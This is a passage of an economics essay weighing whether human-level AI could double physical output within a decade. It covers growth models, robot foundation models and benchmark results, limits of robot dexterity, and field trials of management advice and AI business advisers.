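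Jones and Tonetti also ask what would happen if AI suddenly made some kinds of work unlimited. Software is about 2% of GDP, and with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, unlimited software would raise GDP by only 2%. They assume that all cognitive work, which is anything a person could do remotely at a computer, earns half of labour's pay, or a third of GDP. With an elasticity of 0.3, making that work unlimited would raise GDP by 19%. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) gives the same figure, taken from a later article by Jones. The post describes the automated share as half of all economic inputs, but that share would give a gain of 35%.

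The 19% figure is based on displaced office workers doing nothing else and nobody building more machines. If those workers all took up the remaining human jobs and did them as well as the people already there, the same formula gives a gain of about 48%. If the stock of machines also doubled, output would be 2.4 times its starting level, even with no robots replacing manual workers. Both changes would take years, and it is generous to assume that the office workers would do as well as the existing workers, but a ten-year test has to allow for both changes.

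For long-run growth, Jones and Tonetti build a model in which new ideas improve machines, and better machines take over more tasks, including research tasks, which speeds up the search for ideas. In the slow version, machines keep improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, as they have in private business as a whole. In the fast version, machines everywhere improve 9.5 points a year faster than people, as they have in the computer industry.

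In the slow version, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. Whether people keep 3% of tasks forever or lose them all makes almost no difference for 75 years. In May, Jones (2026) presented a newer run in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that raises these figures slightly. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, cites the paper's forecast that output will be just 4% higher by 2040 as typical of the gap between economists and AI researchers.

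In the fast version of the March paper's model, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. Growth in the newer run reaches 13%, in 2040 according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026). Even at the lower March rates, output would double in about nine years during the 2030s. The dates shouldn't be taken literally, since the fast version starts with the economy already growing at 4.2%, about twice the real rate. But output could double within ten years despite bottlenecks as severe as Jones and Tonetti assume, if machines improve fast enough.

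Jones and Tonetti's model also holds investment at 20% of GDP. Capital starts at 2.5 times yearly output, and 5% of it wears out each year. If capital stayed at 2.5 times output after machines had taken over every task, building more machines would by itself bring growth of only 3% a year (0.20/2.5 − 0.05). Investing half of output would bring 15%. Binder's much higher von Neumann rates come partly from raising investment and directing it to the industries that reproduce fastest, neither of which Jones and Tonetti allow for.

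### How much work would human-level AI leave to people?

Both versions extend a past pace of automation, so neither directly tests what would follow from the arrival of an AI that can do all cognitive work. Nor does a much-quoted estimate by Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate in economics. In 2024 he put AI's contribution to TFP growth over the next decade at under 0.1 percentage points a year, according to Jones and Tonetti. Binder is evidently referring to this estimate when he complains that a laureate forecast a gain of about 1% of GDP by "essentially freezing 2023 capabilities for 10 years". The economists Aghion and Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's empirical choices and arrived at 0.7 points a year. Such numbers may be reasonable forecasts of what AI at its 2023 level could add, but AI has already moved well past that level.

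Cunningham (2026) argues in *Taking AGI literally bananas* that if AI labour and human labour are interchangeable, no human bottleneck can remain, so an economy that still has one does not have AGI. This follows from his definition of AGI, but an AI that matches people at cognitive work may exist for years before robots can wire a house. During those years, the task model describes the economy well.

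Bayesian Investor therefore thinks the elasticity matters less than when general-purpose robots arrive. He expects them around 2030, and growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. On his reading, the slow version of the model implies that machines won't match people at general labour until the 2040s or later. Jones and Tonetti think people will probably keep doing some tasks for decades, including caring for a confused dementia patient at night, running a kindergarten class and rewiring a renovated building.

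Only some of these tasks could hold back industry. The economist Pascual Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, which is essential, from supplementary work, which people can keep doing without limiting growth. A robot economy needs electrical wiring to expand, but it doesn't need more kindergarten teachers. Binder likewise thinks the growth of a machine economy doesn't depend on whether AI can replace doctors, lawyers or babysitters.

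### One task in twenty

Binder replies that displaced workers could do whatever tasks machines can't. He calculates that if people must still do one task in 20, production can grow 20-fold before it needs more workers. He expects that machines will probably be able to do the remaining tasks by then.

Jones and Tonetti consider almost the same case as Binder, in which 5% of tasks always need people. With an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.3, they find that unlimited automation of the other 95% multiplies output by only 3.6, compared with Binder's 20. The results differ because Jones and Tonetti leave the amount of human work in the remaining tasks unchanged, whereas Binder moves the whole workforce into them. Binder also assumes fixed proportions, with no substitution between tasks. Combining an elasticity of 0.3 with a complete move of workers would multiply output by 72.

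Output can double with far fewer than all of the freed workers moving to the remaining tasks. Under fixed proportions, it doubles when twice as many people do those tasks. If machines do 19 tasks in 20, one in every 19 freed workers has to move. If machines do three tasks in four, one in three has to move, and if they do only half, everyone does. Binder's reply is therefore strong when machines can do nearly everything, but weak early on, when they can do less. In all these cases the machines must also do more work, which takes as long as building the extra machines.

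Neither side estimates how quickly people would move between tasks. In Jones and Tonetti's overnight calculation, workers stay where they are, while in their growth model they move instantly to wherever they are most useful. By the ChatGPT count, over seven decades American workers gave up most of the tasks they did in 1950. Large shifts are therefore possible, but the slow arrival of new machines set the pace, so we can infer little from this history about how fast workers could move if they had to.

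A displaced clerk could start carrying materials or clearing jammed machines within days, but learning to wire a building takes years. If newcomers needed four years of training, the number of skilled workers would barely rise at first. To double within a decade, the number would then have to grow by about 12% a year for the remaining six years, instead of 7% a year throughout. Rising pay would attract people, since the scarce tasks earn the most when everything else becomes cheap. Binder expects that more people might work in factories during the early boom. Step-by-step guidance from AI, which Forethought expects to arrive before capable robots, could shorten the training. But people would still have to be willing to leave an office for a building site, perhaps in another region, and licensing rules could keep some out.

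Cunningham argues that slow adjustment wouldn't matter much. If potential output doubles every year, it is 32 times the starting level after five years. An economy that closes just 3.5% of the gap each year would by then have more than doubled its actual output. The weakness of this argument is that potential output depends on factories and machines, which the economy has to build out of its actual output. An economy whose actual output has only doubled couldn't easily have built enough of them to raise its potential output 32-fold.

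### Diminishing returns to capital

Suppose that no human tasks remain. Growth could still slow down if each additional machine added less than the one before. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) argues that forecasts of explosive growth depend on ruling this out. Its starting point is the textbook equation

*Y* = *AK*^α *L*^(1−α)

in which *K* is capital, *L* is labour and *A* is the level of technology. With labour fixed and α below one, doubling the capital less than doubles output. If AI replaces labour, capital includes the AI and robot workers, *L* drops out and α becomes one. Output is then proportional to capital, and growth can continue for as long as people reinvest. The essay calls this a knife-edge: if α is even slightly below one, growth eventually fades, and if it is above one, output races off to infinity.

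The Foundation for American Innovation's essay responds to a 2023 review by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu of the arguments for and against AI causing growth of 30% a year or more. Erdil and Besiroglu called such growth "hard to avoid" even on cautious assumptions. They argue that research can counter diminishing returns, because more output funds more AI researchers, whose ideas make all capital more productive. With this feedback, they find that growth can keep accelerating with α as low as 0.68. The foundation objects that ideas are getting harder to find, citing an estimate that American research productivity halves every 13 years. Erdil and Besiroglu had already used measurements from that same study, so the objection depends on the returns to research falling even further.

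If α is slightly below one, the growth rate eventually falls toward zero, but the effect over the first few doublings is much smaller. The table below starts with capital growing at 23% a year, the earlier estimate for a robot economy with construction lags and continued consumption. It assumes no new ideas and leaves out the extra burden of replacing worn-out equipment, so the growth rate of capital is 0.23*K*^(α−1), with *K* equal to 1 at the start.

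| α | First doubling of output (years) | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 0.9 | 3.5 | 3.8 | 4.1 |
| 0.68 | 5.2 | 7.3 | 10.1 |

Even with strongly diminishing returns, output doubles well within ten years. Wear would lengthen the later doublings more than the first. The objection is therefore a good reason to doubt that output could double every year for decades, but not to doubt that it could double once or twice. The Foundation for American Innovation struggles to imagine sustained 30% growth, but still expects AI to bring a temporary speed-up that "could be quite dramatic". That could be enough for one doubling in a decade.

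The essay also argues that production needs buyers, and that if the owners of capital spent all their income on more capital, output would outrun consumption and profits would collapse. Binder calculates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, which leaves room for at least three doublings. But those people would need incomes to buy the goods, and robots might be competing for their jobs.

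Demand for a single product can stop growing much sooner. The Foundation for American Innovation describes a hypothetical pizzeria that keeps getting more productive until its customers tire of pizza and buy hamburgers. Likewise, a washing machine industry might never sell twice as many machines, however cheaply it could make them. It would then count as transformed only if robots took over most of its production lines.

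## Whether human-level AI could control machines

How much work AI would leave to people depends largely on robots. If machines could wire buildings and fit hoses as well as people can, human labor would be a bottleneck in few parts of industry. Binder expects human-level AI to make such machines possible, because he thinks controlling a robot takes only abilities that remote work already demands.

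### The case from remote work

Binder sees early signs that AI can control machines. Language models control robot arms and fly drones, and robots trained on recordings of human operators can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes.

He also argues that today's hardware is good enough. Besides handling radioactive material, people have used remotely controlled machines to build underwater structures and perform surgery. Amputees farm and weld with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers and no sense of touch. A robot could manage with simple hands too, especially if engineers mounted tools directly on its arm instead of making it grip tools designed for people.

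Operating a robot through its cameras is a remote job, so an AI that could do every remote job could do it. For example, the robot maker 1X plans to let owners of its $20,000 home robot book a human expert to supervise it remotely through unfamiliar chores, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*.

Firms might call an AI human-level because it can design parts and keep accounts, but it might still be bad at controlling machines. While an animator can spend an afternoon correcting one second of movement, a robot has a fraction of a second to tighten its grip on a slipping glass.

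### Moravec's paradox

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec pointed out that engineers could far more easily get a computer to play checkers as well as an adult than to see and move as well as a one-year-old. This became known as Moravec's paradox. He argued that sight and movement have been evolving in animals for hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is recent. The skills people find effortless may therefore be the most complicated to build.

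In recent tests, general-purpose AI models have also been better at moving a robot around than at handling objects with it. In November 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis had nine language models write code to control a simulated humanoid robot. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* reports that all nine got full marks for steering the robot around packages in a warehouse, but none got a single item of laundry into a washing machine. In 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, they put a total of five dishes in the rack. When they managed to lift a box onto a shelf, they always did it by pressing the box between the robot's palms.

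*RoboDojo* (2026), a benchmark by a group of universities, gave a similar result. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra briefly led its ranking on 42 simulated tasks, ahead of models built specially for robots. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* found from the results for each task that Astra excelled at tasks that needed knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to form the largest possible number. Astra did badly at precise movements, such as putting tubes into a rack, and the specialised models did better.

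These results don't refute Binder, who is describing a more capable AI than those tested. Some of the difficulty also came from the software connecting the AI to the robot. Laurente-Ticong describes an experiment by another group, Robocurve, in which Astra used real robot arms to stand three bottles upright. It succeeded in five of ten attempts and took a median of 16.6 minutes. The researchers then added software that let it adjust the arms' speed and send several commands at once. With the same AI model, all ten attempts succeeded, and the median time fell to four minutes. The computing still cost $12.72 per attempt, which is expensive for such a simple task.

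### How a robot foundation model works

Most of the best results in handling objects come from robot foundation models. These are large neural networks trained on many robots and tasks to turn camera images and instructions into movements. A common kind, the vision-language-action model, adds robot control to an AI model that already relates pictures to words.

One example is π0.5, from the American company Physical Intelligence. Arkhangelskiy (2026), in *PhAIL*, tested it on a robot arm that had to move objects from one bin to another. It works in four steps:

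1. A camera behind the arm and another on its wrist each supply an image of 224 by 224 pixels. The model also receives a written instruction and eight numbers that give the position, angle and opening of the gripper.
2. A vision-language model, which has already learned from images and text on the internet, converts all this into a long list of numbers that represents the scene and the task.
3. A smaller network turns that list into a movement. It starts from random numbers and adjusts them in several passes until they form a plausible sequence of 50 small changes in the gripper's position.
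4. Ordinary control software works out the joint angles for each position, and the motors move the arm.

The model produces many movements at once because such models typically run only a few times a second, too slowly to send each command separately, according to *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey of the field. Developers often have the model compute the next sequence while the arm carries out the current one, but each movement then relies on images that are already slightly out of date.

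To collect training data, an operator repeatedly steers the robot through a task by remote control while a computer records the camera images and the matching movements. Training then adjusts the network until the movements it predicts from those images are close to the operator's. Developers usually train the model first on pooled recordings from many robots, often along with videos of people and simulations, and then fine-tune it on the task they want. Some also let the robot practise and use its successes and failures for further training.

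None of the four models that Arkhangelskiy tested could do the bin task without fine-tuning. He trained each on the same 449 demonstrations, about 13 hours of work.

When a small mistake puts the robot in a situation that no demonstration covered, a network trained to copy recorded movements has little relevant training data, and its next mistake may be bigger. Changes that a person would hardly notice can also make it fail more often. When Arkhangelskiy moved the external camera to the other side of the bench, so that one bin partly hid the other, the share of items that Nvidia's GR00T N1.6 model moved successfully fell from 58% to 36%.

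### Too little data and no touch

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks lack of data is the main reason robots lag behind chatbots. In *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* (2025), he estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view everything used to train a large vision-language model. Robots need video paired with exact motor commands, and the largest such collection he knew of held about one year's worth.

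He sees problems with both obvious substitutes, simulation and online video. Simulations work well for walking and flying, but an error of less than a millimetre in how surfaces touch can make a robot drop a glass of water. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, much of it showing people using their hands, but researchers can't yet recover precise finger movements from flat images.

Goldberg remarks that at the current rate, collecting enough robot data would take 100,000 years. That rate has already risen. *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (2026) describes a model trained on about 20,000 hours of recordings, or 2.3 years, from nine types of two-armed robot. If 100,000 robots worked 20 hours a day, they would record more than 80,000 years of experience every year. The shortage could end soon after useful robots became common, but developers need the data to make the robots useful in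 the first place. The robots would also have to do varied work, since a million hours of recordings of the same weld would do little to prepare a robot for other tasks.

Rodney Brooks, whose companies have built robots from the Roomba vacuum cleaner to factory arms, argues in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025) that developers are collecting the wrong kind of data. He points out that a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, with about 1,000 at the tip of each finger. A video of a hand at work records none of what these receptors detect. Brooks argues that machine learning succeeded with speech and pictures partly because engineers had already worked out how to record and transmit them without losing what people need, which nobody has done for touch.

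Brooks describes an experiment in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. When researchers numbed her fingertips, she fumbled repeatedly and took four times as long. He concludes that profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity are more than ten years away. He has a commercial interest, since his company sells wheeled warehouse robots and he complains that investors prefer humanoids.

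The experiment shows that touch makes people much faster, but the woman still lit the match. Robots have also progressed faster than some sceptics expected. Brooks cites 15 challenges that his colleague Benjie Holson devised for humanoid robots, all easy for an eight-year-old, such as hanging up a shirt with one sleeve inside out. Robots beat the test within months, according to the headline of Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*. Holson now thinks home robots are at least six years away, whereas he used to say at least 15.

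*Where Autonomy Works*, a review by Rivière and Denain (2026) for the research group Epoch AI, reports that Physical Intelligence's robots succeeded about 52% of the time on the challenges they attempted. Saying that they "beat" the challenges is therefore generous. One of the robots could turn a key in a lock, which Holson considered extremely hard without force sensing, but it took about five times as long as a person.

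### What robots achieved in tests

On unfamiliar tasks or in unfamiliar places, the best success rates that developers report are slightly above 50%. Figure, an American robot maker, sent its humanoids into 30 homes they had never entered to tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds. By the company's count, they completed 56% of the trials, according to Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes*. An otherwise comparable model that was not pretrained on Figure's recordings of human behaviour completed 9%. The Chinese company X Square Robot claims a 55.1% success rate on 312 tasks for which its model had no specific training, according to Exame's *IA para robôs chineses acerta pouco mais da metade das tarefas inéditas* (2026). Nobody independent has confirmed either company's results.

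Robots do better when they have been trained on the task and only the surroundings change. *WLA³* (2026), which introduces a new model, reports 81.9% success on six tasks with altered object positions, lighting and backgrounds. New objects seem to be harder than new backgrounds. Google tested several versions of its Gemini Robotics model for *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), and all had low success rates with unfamiliar objects.

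Comparing such percentages across tests is risky. π0.5 scored 66% in the WLA³ test, but R&D World's *NVIDIA-backed robotics startup RLWRLD targets dexterous labor worth trillions with RLDX-1* reports that it scored only about 40% in a test by the start-up RLWRLD. In both cases the testers were promoting a rival model. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) also notes that researchers usually run fewer than 15 trials. If a robot succeeds in seven out of ten, its true success rate could plausibly be from 40% to 89%.

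Arkhangelskiy's test is more trustworthy because his company, Positronic Robotics, built none of the four models, the operators didn't know which one was running, and he published a video of every run. The robot had to move spoons, towels, scissors and batteries from bin to bin. The table gives the results published at PhAIL's launch in March 2026 for people and the two best models.

| Who controls the work | Items per hour | Items moved before time ran out | Minutes between failures or human help |
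|---|---|---|---|
| Person, by hand | 1,331 | 100% | – |
| Person, steering the robot | 330 | 100% | – |
| π0.5 | 64 | 48.5% | 4.0 |
| GR00T N1.6 | 60 | 47.7% | 3.9 |

The second row separates the effects of poor control from those of poor hardware. A person controlling the same arm, fitted with a simple two-fingered gripper, moved every item and worked five times as fast as the best AI. The later paper puts the gap at about seven times because it counts each lost item as a very long attempt. An AI that controlled the robot as well as a person does could therefore close this gap without new hardware.

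The robot would still be four times slower than a person working by hand. Running day and night all year, it would do the work of about one full-time employee, whereas Binder's growth calculation assumes it does the work of four. His $30,000 robot would take five or six months to pay for itself instead of six weeks, so it would still be a good investment. An AI might also control the robot better than the human operator, who has to work through a remote-control device. However, moving objects between bins is easy compared with most factory work, and a clumsy gripper might make some harder jobs impossible at any speed.

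Robots run much longer without help when the job hardly varies. DYNA Robotics says its robot folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours with no human intervention and a 99.4% success rate. Rivière and Denain, who cite this claim, also report that the company's robots folded over 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months.

### Why 99% per step isn't enough

Suppose a job has 100 steps, and a robot gets each step right 99% of the time. If every step has to succeed and errors are independent, the robot would finish the whole job about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). With 99.9% per step, it would finish about 90% of the time. To finish 99% of the time, it would need 99.99% per step, or one error in 10,000 steps.

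Noticing and retrying failed steps can help a robot more than making fewer mistakes. A robot with a 99% chance of completing each step of a 100-step job finishes the whole job 37% of the time. If it detects each failed step and retries it once, with the same 99% chance, only one step in 10,000 still fails, and it finishes the job 99% of the time. But the robot can't retry a step after it has shattered the part. If one mistake in ten can't be fixed, the success rate is only about 90%. In Arkhangelskiy's test, π0.5 lost about 4% of the items by dropping them outside the workspace, where it couldn't retrieve them.

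### Robots at paid work

At BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, Figure's humanoid robot Figure 02 picked up sheet-metal parts and positioned them for welding. BMW says that over ten months in 2025 the robot moved more than 90,000 parts in about 1,250 hours and helped produce over 30,000 cars. That is about 72 parts an hour, for about 29 hours a week. According to Market Business News, BMW put up extra safety barriers and improved the factory's wireless network for the trial. The robot did a real job for months, but the job was a single repetitive task at a site prepared for it.

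Ambi Robotics, which Goldberg co-founded, runs machines that sort parcels in warehouses and postal centres. He says they sorted more than 100 million parcels in four years and gathered 22 years of operating data, as much as five or six machines would collect running nonstop. A few times an hour, a machine drops a parcel and needs a person's help. If the 22 years cover all the parcels, each machine sorts about 520 an hour and drops less than 1% of them. The machines' software combines machine learning with conventional engineering, which Goldberg considers the quickest way to get robots working and collecting data.

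Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed robot arm that puts goods into storage compartments and picks them out, handles a much wider range of objects. Rivière and Denain say it works at close to human speed and calls a person when it can't handle an item. It operates in an area that people don't enter. According to R&D World, it can handle about three-quarters of the types of items in Amazon's warehouses.

A decade earlier, robots were far from capable of this. In Amazon's first picking contest, the best robot sorted about 30 items an hour and failed with 16% of them, while a person could sort about 400 an hour (*Analysis and Observations from the First Amazon Picking Challenge*, 2016).

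These figures come mostly from the companies themselves, so they deserve less trust than results from a blind test. Still, firms keep robots in service only if they are useful. The successful ones repeat one kind of task in a place that stays the same, with people nearby to handle exceptions. Rivière and Denain find the same pattern more broadly, and consider adapting to new objects, places and tasks the main obstacle to wider use.

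### What better AI would fix

Robots are poorly controlled mostly because the AI running them isn't intelligent enough, at least for simple tasks, since people can do much more with the same machines. A human operator sees that a towel has slipped, works out why and tries another grip. An AI that could do the same would make the robot more reliable over long jobs, because it could correct most of its own mistakes.

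Human-level AI would also help with the engineering that each new site needs. Amit Goel of Nvidia says that, besides a robot and a capable model, each deployment needs a team on site, knowledge of the industry and data from the customer. R&D World reports that RLWRLD sends its own engineers into factories to do this work. Human-level AI could do much of it remotely, for many sites at once. It could also redesign production around simple robots, so that the work required less dexterity. The Chinese battery maker CATL says its humanoids already plug flexible cables into battery packs at human speed, with 99% reliability.

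Less of this is possible in construction, because building sites are untidy and change every day. The fastest-growing economy in Binder's calculation devotes a fifth of its output to construction, so this is a serious limitation. Factories will probably automate well before building sites do, even if the same AI runs the robots in both.

Whether better AI would solve the data shortage depends on how efficiently it learns. People with about 20 years of experience can pick up a new manual job in days or weeks. An AI that learned as efficiently would need far fewer recordings than the 100,000 years' worth implied by Goldberg's comparison, and Binder includes learning on the job among the skills that remote work demands. But AI models have become good at much office work by training on enormous amounts of text, without learning as efficiently as people do. A future model could match people at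 desk work through the same kind of training and still need thousands of robots to practise on.

Human-level AI can't make up for a missing touch sensor when a robot has to feel a part slip or a screw catch out of the camera's view. It also can't make a weak hand last longer. Brooks says that nobody has yet built jointed robot fingers strong and durable enough for real industrial use, which is why most robots still have two-fingered grippers or suction cups. AI engineers could design better fingers quickly, but testing them would take time. At one grip every five seconds, a million grips take about two months, and a finger that breaks near the end has to be redesigned and tested again.

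## Experiments on giving factory workers and managers better instructions

Even if robots stay clumsy for years, human-level AI could raise physical output by directing people, who already have capable hands. In a Forethought paper, Davidson and Hadshar estimate a tenfold gain by multiplying three factors: about 2 for more productive workers, 3 for better-run firms and 2 for more people doing manual work. The product is 12, which they round down to 10. They call the paper a rough research note and say they are unsure how large the gains would be.

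### Where the tenfold estimate comes from

The factor for workers comes from studies of how much output varies within a firm. The very best workers, those three standard deviations above the mean, produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average. If performance follows a bell curve, only about one worker in 740 is that good. Davidson and Hadshar also mention that American labourers earn between $13 and $26 an hour, but pay depends on region and employer as well as on skill.

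An AI that watched an average worker could teach them the best worker's technique, such as where to stand and which part to pick up first. It couldn't give them the best worker's strength or years of practice, and it might not make them want to work harder. In many factories, machines also set the pace of work, so a worker who learns to fit a washing machine's hoses in half the time will have to wait for the next machine unless somebody speeds up the line.

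Davidson and Hadshar ask how much an average firm would gain by moving two standard deviations up the productivity scale. Estimates from the research they use range from 1.7 to 3.7 times. They stop at two standard deviations because AI without robots can't quickly replace a firm's old equipment.

The lower figure fits American plants that make nearly identical goods. *Does Management Matter?* (Bloom, Eifert and colleagues, 2011) cites research on makers of cement, ice, white bread and oak flooring. A plant at the 90th percentile of productivity in these industries was twice as productive as one at the 10th. If productivity follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a plant two standard deviations above the typical one is about 1.7 times as productive.

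Advice could deliver only part of that difference, because a leading plant may have newer machines, a better site or more skilled staff. If it leads because it hired the best workers, multiplying the gain for firms by the gain for workers counts the same advantage twice. Practices that look like bad management may also suit local conditions. For example, many economists used to assume that factories in poor countries skip quality control because low wages make it cheap to repair defects.

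The third factor requires as many newcomers as there are manual workers now. Doubling the workforce without adding machines would raise output about 1.6-fold under the textbook equation for capital and labour, with capital's share at one-third, and only 1.4-fold if the elasticity of substitution between the two is 0.3. These formulas underestimate the gain for a plant that stands idle at night, because the newcomers could work a second shift on the same machines.

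Multiplying the three factors also assumes that machines and materials never limit output. Making ten times as much cloth takes ten times as much yarn, and a loom has a top speed no matter how good the weaver's instructions are.

### What better management achieved

Bloom and his colleagues tested something close to the second factor in 28 cotton-weaving plants in western India, owned by 17 firms that averaged about 270 employees each. The researchers hired an international consultancy, which chose 38 practices that are standard in American, European and Japanese factories, such as maintaining machines regularly, recording why they break down and keeping the floor tidy. Consultants spent a month in each plant working out what was wrong. In a randomly chosen group of plants, they then stayed for four more months to help the staff make the changes.

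In the version of their study published in 2013, Bloom and colleagues estimated that productivity rose by 17% in the first year. They had estimated 11% in an earlier working paper. The Innovation Growth Lab, which catalogues such trials, reports that quality defects fell by about a third and output rose by 9.4%. Annual profits rose by about $325,000. Output may have risen less than productivity partly because the mills already ran around the clock.

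A threefold improvement is a gain of 200%, about twelve times what the consultants achieved. They had only a few months and a fixed list of practices, so somebody who ran a mill for years might do much better. But these mills had more room for improvement than most factories in rich countries. They averaged 2.6 on a five-point scale of management practices, while American manufacturers averaged 3.3.

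The comparison plants also received a month of diagnostic consulting, so the 17% gain is the effect of adding four months of practical help. Plants that received only the diagnosis typically didn't adopt the more complex practices, such as daily quality meetings, according to the Innovation Growth Lab. An AI that only sent owners a list of improvements might therefore achieve much less than one that also helped put them into practice.

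The owners hadn't made these changes before mainly because they lacked information. Some had never heard of the practices, and many thought their quality was good enough because it matched that of other local firms. AI could spread such knowledge cheaply, whereas Bloom and colleagues estimate that firms would have paid about $250,000 for the consultants' help. However, owners who see no problem may not ask for advice even if it is free. The researchers offered free consulting to 66 firms, and only 17 agreed. Those that refused mostly said they didn't need help or that it would take too much of their senior managers' time, about a day a week.

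In *Do Management Interventions Last?*, Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues (2020) found that nine years after the experiment, the plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted. But they still used many more of them than the comparison plants did, and still performed better. Firms had copied the practices to their other plants, but few practices had spread between firms.

Bloom and colleagues reported in 2018 that two of the most common explanations for dropping a practice were that managers had left and that directors had no time. An AI manager would be a good remedy for both, since it could stay for decades and check the quality records every day.

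In its entry on the follow-up, the Innovation Growth Lab also reports that the number of employees fell by a quarter and looms per employee rose by 26.7%. A mill that runs the same looms with fewer people is more productive, but it doesn't necessarily weave more cloth. Such a gain helps double physical output only if the people who leave produce something elsewhere.

The United States government tried management training on a much larger scale during the Second World War. Between 1940 and 1945, its Training Within Industry programme sent instructors into factories involved in war production. For *The Dynamics and Spillovers of Management Interventions*, Bianchi and Giorcelli (2022) collected data on all 11,575 firms that applied and found that the training improved firms' performance for many years and also benefited other firms in their supply chains. The results are fairly credible because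 chance played a large part in which instructors went to which firms, as Bianchi and Giorcelli (2019) explain in an earlier version of the paper, *Not All Management Training Is Created Equal*.

The programme makes it more plausible that better management could spread through an economy within a few years. With AI, there would also be no shortage of instructors. But wartime firms had unusually strong reasons to accept help, and training was one of many things that raised wartime production.

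### Why people ignore good advice

In Sialkot, a Pakistani city that made about 40% of the world's footballs, firms ignored an improvement they could have had for free. Workers there cut hexagons and pentagons from sheets of artificial leather with a metal die. Atkin, Chaudhry and colleagues (*Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption*, 2014) invented a die that fits more pentagons onto each sheet. It cuts total costs by about 1%, which matters in an industry with profit margins of 8%.

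The researchers gave the die to 35 randomly chosen firms in May 2012. Fifteen months later, only five had used it to make more than 1,000 balls. But the die worked well. One of the largest firms in the city, which had received nothing from the researchers, bought 32 of the dies.

When the researchers asked the other firms why they weren't using the new die, the most common answer was that the cutters refused. More than 90% of firms paid workers by the piece. The die slowed cutters down while they learned to use it, so they would earn less and the owner would keep the savings. Some workers misled owners about how useful it was. The firm that bought 32 dies paid its workers a monthly salary and a bonus.

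Atkin's team then tested whether pay was the problem. In a random half of the firms that were still in business and still had the die, they offered one cutter and one printer about a month's wages each for showing the owner that they could use it. Five of the 13 firms in this half that hadn't yet adopted the die then did so, compared with none of the 13 non-adopters in the other half. These numbers are small, but the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The two bonuses came to $270, while the die would save the median firm about $490 a month.

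Human-level AI could probably have designed the die. It might also have noticed the problem with pay, since the researchers found their first clues by questioning and visiting firms. But an owner would still have had to believe the AI over an experienced cutter, and then change how the firm paid people.

AI-directed labour could meet the same resistance in a stronger form. A worker who wears a camera and doubles their output on an AI's advice may expect the employer to halve the rate per piece. Atkin and colleagues mention earlier economic theory that workers paid by the piece may hide improvements for fear of a lower rate. Employers can overcome this fear by sharing the gains, and in Sialkot quite small payments to workers were enough at some firms. But nobody knows how workers would respond to constant direction, which is far more demanding than using a new cutting tool.

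### Trials in which AI gave the advice

*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with 640 Kenyan owners of small businesses such as fast-food shops and poultry farms. In 2023, the researchers gave a randomly chosen group an AI adviser based on GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. These owners could ask it questions through WhatsApp, and it answered each one with three to five practical suggestions. The other owners received a standard business guide.

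The researchers detected no average effect on revenue or profit over the next two months. A modest benefit is possible, but they could rule out one as large as other researchers had found when AI helped people write. A business owner can't just copy and paste advice about hiring or prices, because somebody has to act on it.

The average combined different results for stronger and weaker businesses. Those that had been doing well may have gained about 15%, although the evidence for this is weak. Those that had been doing badly did nearly 10% worse with the AI than they would have without it. The researchers first thought that the weaker owners had asked for help with harder problems. In the later journal version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, they concluded that both groups asked similar questions and received similar advice, but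 chose to follow different parts of it.

In Kenya, AI widened the performance gap, which counts against the tenfold estimate's assumption that AI brings average performers closer to the best. An AI with information about the whole business might avoid this by telling the owner which suggestion to follow, if the owner followed it.

Few of those businesses depended on manual skill. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested AI guidance in hands-on work in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They asked 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to carry out laboratory tasks, such as keeping cells alive in culture. The participants, mostly undergraduates, worked for up to 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. They received safety training but no instruction in the work itself. All of them could search the internet, and a randomly chosen half could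 also consult the best AI models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. With AI, 5.2% did, compared with 6.6% without it, so there was no significant benefit. But only nine participants in the whole trial completed all three, so it could easily have missed a real benefit. Results for single tasks were more encouraging. In cell culture, 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance, and those with AI succeeded about six days sooner. After seeing the results, the researchers combined all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

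Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model. Sterile technique may be easier to learn by watching someone's hands than by reading about it. Hong and colleagues also found that the models gave usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture but often recommended the wrong materials for another task, a mistake that novices would struggle to notice. Two-fifths of the participants with access to AI never sent it a picture of their work.

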